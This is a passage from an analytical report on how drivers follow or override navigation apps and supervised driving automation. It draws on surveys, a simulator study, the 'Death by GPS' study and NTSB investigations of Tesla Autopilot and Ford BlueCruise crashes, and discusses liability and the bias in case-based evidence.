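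The comparison suggests that a system prevents more crashes if it can act without the driver. Emergency braking can work even if the driver ignores the warning, so its success is weak evidence that drivers follow warnings. A lane departure warning can prevent a crash only if the driver responds. But the systems also address different kinds of crash, some of which may be easier to prevent.

Crash studies may also understate the benefit of these systems because some drivers switch them off. Suppose half the owners in a study had turned their lane warnings off, as in the 2016 check, and both halves would have crashed equally often without the warnings. An overall reduction of 3 to 11 per cent would then mean a reduction of 6 to 22 per cent among drivers who kept the warnings on. But those drivers may have been more careful to begin with, in which case the effect of the warnings would be smaller.

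The evidence is less encouraging for supervised automation. In 2020, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that adaptive cruise control may have safety benefits beyond those of collision warnings and emergency braking. Neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centring. Crash totals alone can't show whether lane centring makes little difference to crashes or prevents some and causes others by making drivers less attentive.

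### What drivers say about their systems

Regular users of supervised automation describe much the same behaviour as the recordings show. Mueller and colleagues summarise an IIHS survey of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT. When the system was on, these drivers tended to do things they weren't supposed to, more often and for longer, and they believed this was safer than doing the same things while driving manually.

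Drivers with that belief are following their own judgement when they look at a phone, because they have decided, perhaps wrongly, that the car can cope. The recordings support the survey's account of what drivers do, but only the survey shows what they believed.

Owners can also misunderstand how their car works. In another IIHS survey, most drivers believed they could make small steering corrections without switching the automation off, whether or not this was true of their car. A driver who wrongly believes this could nudge the wheel without realising that the car has stopped steering.

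Other drivers rely on the car because they know their own abilities are limited. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, summarising a September 2026 New York Times report, describes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night. She said the car had kept her from hitting a pedestrian. Deferring to a car that detects hazards better than the driver does is reasonable, but supervised automation depends on a driver who can catch the car's mistakes.

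Drivers who have not used a system can say only what they expect to want. *ISA in the USA?* asked 1,802 American drivers about one of three kinds of speed assistance: warnings, feedback through the accelerator, or a limit on the car's speed. They were more willing to accept advice than a system that acts on its own. IIHS's *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows* reports that 65 per cent of those asked about warnings would want the system in their next car if most other vehicles had it, compared with 51 and 52 per cent for the other two.

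Specialists worry more about drivers trusting cars too much. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey, paid for by the brake maker Brembo, of more than 1,000 people working in transport. Thirty per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems could do. These figures are expert opinion and do not measure how often drivers misuse the systems or how many crashes result.

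### Following advice while doubting it

Interviews can reveal disagreements that recordings miss. For *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues put 16 young adults in a driving simulator, on a circular road with 39 other cars. A marker on the speedometer showed a recommended speed, intended to reduce stop-and-go traffic. The researchers told the drivers to follow the advice unless it seemed unsafe. Each driver tried nine versions of the system and discussed each one afterwards.

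All 16 said they were very uncomfortable with advice to drive too fast, and chose to ignore it. They also disliked advice to drive too slowly, and some worried that the drivers behind would blame them for the hold-up, but some followed it anyway. Similarly, people in the balloon experiments generally accepted advice to be careful more readily than advice to be bold. However, the researchers' instructions in this driving study explicitly allowed drivers to reject unsafe advice, so drivers who ignored a dangerously high speed were also complying with the researchers.

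Eight of the 16 participants said they would ignore at least some of the advice after losing trust in the system. Some wanted to ignore a system completely and followed it only because the study required them to. These drivers meet all three conditions for following a machine against their own judgement, but they were deferring to the researchers more than to the machine. One participant said that in real life they would listen to the system for two minutes and then ignore it.

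Drivers who objected to the advice to drive slowly because there was plenty of room ahead may have been rejecting good advice. Leaving a gap can help smooth out stop-and-go traffic, even though it looks wasteful to the driver. Hasan and colleagues analysed how people felt about the advice, not whether each rejection made the traffic better or worse.

Drivers accepted nearly all the re-routing suggestions in Schmidt and colleagues' on-road study, but acceptance alone doesn't show which route they would otherwise have chosen. One of Hasan and colleagues' participants said they would follow advice more closely in an unfamiliar area, where drivers are also least likely to recognise a wrong instruction. In a field study, researchers could ask drivers to choose a route before the navigation system recommends one, record which route they take, and use traffic data to estimate which would have been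 faster.

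## Crashes and navigation accidents as case evidence

Drivers follow route guidance more often than any other machine advice, and most of its mistakes delay them by only a few minutes. But occasionally a driver ends up in a swamp or on a railway line. These cases involve real roads and real danger, but they usually become known only because the journey ended badly, and there is seldom a record of what the driver thought of the advice.

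### Accidents blamed on navigation

*Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of such incidents. Police departments and safety agencies had no suitable records, so the researchers borrowed a method from public health and searched English-language news reports from 2010 onwards. They found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and repeated accounts left 158 separate incidents, which two researchers trained in geography and computer science classified.

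Fifty-two people died in 44 of the incidents, and another 23 incidents caused serious injuries. More than half caused no deaths or serious injuries. Of all the incidents, 90 were crashes, 51 of which involved a single vehicle. In 31, people became stranded or stuck, and in 25 they made long detours. The rest involved driving on the wrong side of the road or trespassing.

The reports gave enough detail to identify a technical cause in 120 incidents:

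| What went wrong with the navigation | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong details about a road, such as its surface, width or height limit | 64 | Lorries sent along roads with low bridges |
| Unclear instructions or maps | 18 | A driver turned onto a railway track beside a slip road |
| Unsuitable or poorly explained choice of route | 18 | A couple chose the "shortest" route, along a little-maintained road in Nevada |
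| Wrong destination, or wrong location for an address | 15 | Skiers bound for La Plagne arrived in Plagne, 715 km away |
| Missing or wrong roads and other features | 5 | – |

This classification covers what went wrong with the technology, not whether drivers had doubted its advice. The drivers' own explanations suggest that many had no doubts. One who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". A British family spent four days stranded on a muddy road in Australia after following what they thought was a useful shortcut.

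Some drivers misunderstood correct advice. One woman's device told her to take the first left at a roundabout. It was night, and the first left was a motorway exit ramp. She entered the motorway in the wrong direction and died. She presumably thought she was on the right road, so she had not overruled her own judgement.

A Belgian woman who set out for a nearby railway station and ended up in Croatia is a more likely example of a driver deferring to her navigation system. She must have passed many signs in other languages, though she may not have noticed them.

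Distraction played a part in 21 of the 44 fatal incidents. In five of those 21, the driver was using a nonessential feature, such as the zoom. Navigation can therefore contribute to a death by drawing the driver's eyes from the road even when its directions are right, and such deaths are not evidence that drivers follow bad advice.

In the reports that showed whether the driver was local, 78 per cent of drivers were not. This fits the idea that visitors are less able to recognise a wrong instruction, but visitors also use navigation more. Their risk would be about 3.5 times that of locals if they did half of all driving with navigation, but about 1.2 times if they did three quarters of it.

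### A bridge that was no longer there

A later death shows how little information a driver in an unfamiliar area may have for judging an app's directions. On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party through an unfamiliar neighbourhood in Hickory, North Carolina. According to Carrier Management (2023), his family says that Google Maps directed him across a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His car fell into a creek and he drowned. NewsNation's *Family sues Google after father drives off bridge to his death* describes the night as dark and rainy.

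The family sued Google for negligence in September 2023, alleging that people had told the company about the collapse and that it had not updated the map. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) reports their claim that the bridge had no markings or barricades. No court had tested these allegations when the family filed the suit.

If the family is right, Paxson followed wrong directions with no visible reason to doubt them. In that case, he made a commission error but did not act against his own judgement. Relying on the directions was also reasonable, since a map very rarely routes anyone over a missing bridge.

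### A driver who had seen the fault before

The driver in a crash in Mountain View, California, did have a reason to doubt Tesla's Autopilot. On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work with Autopilot controlling the steering and speed. The car left its lane, entered the wedge of road between the motorway and an exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. Huang died in hospital. The main account is *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame.

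Four days earlier, Huang had texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the same junction. The car's logs recorded two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. Each time, Autopilot steered left and Huang corrected it within two seconds. The logs had no location data, but the investigators inferred from his routine that both events happened near the same exit. His family and a friend said it had happened many times.

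On the day of the crash, the car began steering left 5.9 seconds before impact, about 170 metres from the barrier. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate towards the 75 mph that Huang had set. It gave no warning, and he neither braked nor steered. A strategy game was open on his phone, which was using about as much data as online play requires. The NTSB concluded that the game had probably distracted him and that he had relied too much on Autopilot.

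Huang knew that Autopilot was unreliable at this junction and still left it in control. He does not seem to have been watching in the last six seconds, so he probably did not decide to let the car leave its lane. He may have expected the car to swerve occasionally and assumed he would catch it, as he had before. In that case, he trusted his own supervision too much, and more than he trusted the machine. Even a driver who catches 95 per cent of such swerves is more likely than not to miss at least one out of 14.

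Huang's local knowledge helped him recognise the fault, but only when he was looking. He kept playing after the near miss on 19 March, and his phone recorded the game as active during his commute every morning that week. Autopilot was also on during those periods, which suggests that he played because the car was steering, but the overlap could be chance. Autopilot was active for about three quarters of his last trip. If that was typical, there was about a one in three chance that it would have been on while he played on all four earlier mornings, even if he paid no attention to whether it was on.

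### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways, but they must still watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. In each case, another driver had just swerved around the stationary vehicle. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered to avoid the crash.

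In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford driver following navigation directions to a charging station hit a stationary Honda, killing its driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, as the car travelled about 167 metres, the Ford driver looked mostly at the central screen, where the directions would have appeared. He looked through the windscreen three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total.

Ford's monitoring system nevertheless classed the driver as attentive. It alerts drivers only when they look away continuously for more than five seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could therefore look at the road only about 4 per cent of the time and never receive an alert.

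In the other crash, in Philadelphia, two people died. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the Ford driver, that cannabis might have worsened the impairment, and that she had probably been using her phone. She was also driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The monitoring system could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

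The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. That is plausible, but the agency inferred it from the drivers' inattention, and drivers without automation also look at screens and drink. The evidence would be stronger if investigators could show that these drivers were more careful with BlueCruise off.

The Swedish test-track drivers saw the obstacle and still expected the car to cope. The San Antonio driver barely looked at the road, so he had little chance to form such an expectation about the Honda in his path. A crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018 resembled the test-track experiments in how the obstacle came into view. The car ahead of a Tesla on Autopilot changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine, and the Tesla then accelerated into the fire engine.

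Sina Auto's *把辅助驾驶当“司机”，小车撞得稀巴烂！* (2026), which reproduces traffic-police material, describes a crash on a motorway in Fujian, China. The driver was using supervised automation and operating the navigation on a phone when the car hit people setting up roadworks, injuring two. As in San Antonio, navigation seems to have contributed by distracting the driver, not by giving a bad instruction.

The NTSB issued its findings on Ford's BlueCruise on 31 March 2026. It recommended that the system detect repeated short distractions and that regulators set standards for monitoring drivers. According to KTVZ, Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had also opened a defect investigation, according to WardsAuto. Prosecutors had charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence,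 but The Republic reported at the time of the findings that the case had no trial date.

### Obeying an instruction or failing to watch

News reports often describe all these drivers as trusting a machine blindly, although they made different mistakes.

| Case | What the driver did | Evidence of a contrary judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Misunderstood a correct instruction | None |
| Collapsed bridge, Hickory | Followed a wrong instruction | None, and reportedly no visible warning |
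| Mountain View | Left the steering to the car | Knew of the fault, but probably wasn't watching when it recurred |
| San Antonio | Left the steering and speed to the car | None, and barely looked at the road |
| Philadelphia | Left the steering and speed to the car | None, and was impaired and probably using a phone |

Only the two navigation cases involve an instruction. The other three drivers relied on the car in a broad sense and failed to act when it gave no warning. Better directions might have saved Paxson, who could have been fully attentive and still driven off the bridge. They would not have helped Huang, though a system that detected when he had stopped watching might have saved him.

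### Who is responsible

Car makers spell out the driver's duty under supervised automation in their manuals. Ford tells drivers, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times". The manual for Huang's Tesla contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot features. Before using Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, drivers also had to accept a notice that it was unsuitable for roads with faded lane markings.

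The lane markings were faded where Huang's car left its lane, so Tesla had in effect warned him not to use Autosteer there. But Tesla had designed Autopilot to work wherever it detected lane markings. When the car was following another vehicle at motorway speed, Autopilot also waited three minutes after last detecting a hand on the wheel before it first reminded the driver, and a car at 65 mph travels more than three miles in that time.

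Tesla's safety case depended on drivers obeying warnings that the car did little to enforce. The NTSB argued that manufacturers should plan for foreseeable misuse. In 2017, it recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions and monitor drivers' attention more effectively, and in 2020 it classed the company's response to both recommendations as unacceptable.

Warnings help even less when they omit something important. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the two Fords was designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle, so that it would not brake for harmless objects such as signs and bridges. The manual did not mention this. Drivers still had a general duty to watch the road, but one who had read every page would not have known that the cruise control would not slow down for the Honda.

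A product's name can also undermine its warnings. Tesla called Autosteer a "Beta" feature, saying this was "to encourage a higher level of vigilance". But many people associate the name Autopilot with a system that can be left unsupervised. None of the crash investigations isolated the effect of the name, however, and Huang knew from experience that the system made mistakes.

Courts can divide responsibility between driver and manufacturer. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (*Benavides v. Tesla*). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.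 Tesla said it would appeal.

The verdict shows that a driver's obvious inattention does not necessarily clear the manufacturer. But the 33 per cent share of fault is a legal judgement, not a measurement of how much Autopilot influenced the driver. Punitive damages, which made up more than four fifths of what Tesla had to pay, are meant to punish a company's conduct.

An NTSB finding of "probable cause" does not settle liability either, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's findings can also involve organisations that had nothing to do with the car. An earlier crash had crushed the energy-absorbing cushion in front of the Mountain View barrier, and the authorities had not repaired it when Huang crashed there 11 days later. The NTSB concluded that he would probably have survived if they had repaired it.

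Researchers have disagreed about how much to expect of drivers who use navigation. Lin and colleagues argued that designers should prevent drivers' errors instead of blaming them. SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes later work by a Swiss team that favours giving drivers more responsibility. That makes sense when drivers ignore a sign closing a track to vehicles, but it would not have helped Paxson if there was no sign.

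### How cases reach the record

Cases like these can't show how often drivers follow bad advice. Suppose navigation directs 10,000 drivers towards a closed road. If 9,900 see the barrier and turn back, 100 drive on and one of those has an accident, only that driver will be in the news, even though 99 per cent turned back. When good advice prevents an accident, there is no report. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that navigation has probably saved many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency help.

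The selection can also distort comparisons between types of accident. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57 per cent of the crashes Lin and colleagues found, compared with 15 per cent in a representative sample of US crashes. They took this as a sign that navigation causes different kinds of crash. But people ask how a lorry got stuck under a low bridge, whereas a reporter may never ask about the navigation after a collision at an ordinary junction.

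Other cases go unrecorded because nobody survives to explain them or the data are missing. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum. The car's module that should have saved road images and sensor detections had recorded nothing about the crash.

Drivers also have reasons to blame the device. One man caught driving the wrong way along an Australian highway for more than 10 km said his navigation was at fault. He may have been right, but blaming the navigation also sounds better to a police officer than admitting he wasn't looking. A driver facing prosecution has a similar reason to exaggerate how much they trusted the automation.

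Manufacturers have the opposite incentive. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla said publicly that Huang's hands had been off the wheel for six seconds and that he had a clear view of the barrier, according to CarAdvice's *Tesla Model X*. But the car's sensor could have missed a hand resting on the wheel. The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation after the company released details of the crash, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018).

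Hindsight makes drivers' mistakes look more obvious than they were. Lin and colleagues quote an observer who wondered why drivers "wouldn't question driving into a puddle that doesn't seem to end". Someone who knows the puddle was a lake will find it hard to imagine seeing only its edge, at night, with a navigation arrow pointing ahead. Witnesses at the scene may also be unreliable. The driver who avoided the Honda in San Antonio said its hazard lights weren't working, but a police photograph taken after the crash shows one lit.

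### What experiments have not shown

Huang's text message avoids several of these problems because he wrote it before the crash, when he had no accident to explain and no researcher had asked for his opinion. Together with the logs, it shows that a driver can discover a serious fault, correct it, tell a friend about it and still rely on the system in the same place four days later. One case is enough to show that experiencing a dangerous failure does not always make drivers careful enough to prevent the next one.

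No laboratory could ethically have reproduced the whole sequence, which combined weeks of commuting, a private habit of playing games and a real risk of death. Most experiments also leave out people like the three killed in the BlueCruise crashes, who were all in other vehicles and had not chosen to trust the automation.

Researchers could use case reports to find places where accidents recur, then measure how often drivers there refuse bad advice. In the Swiss town of Herisau, navigation systems repeatedly send cars and delivery vans up a steep gravel track closed to vehicles. A camera at the entrance could count how many drivers turn back and how many continue past the sign, and researchers could stop some from each group to ask what they had seen and thought.
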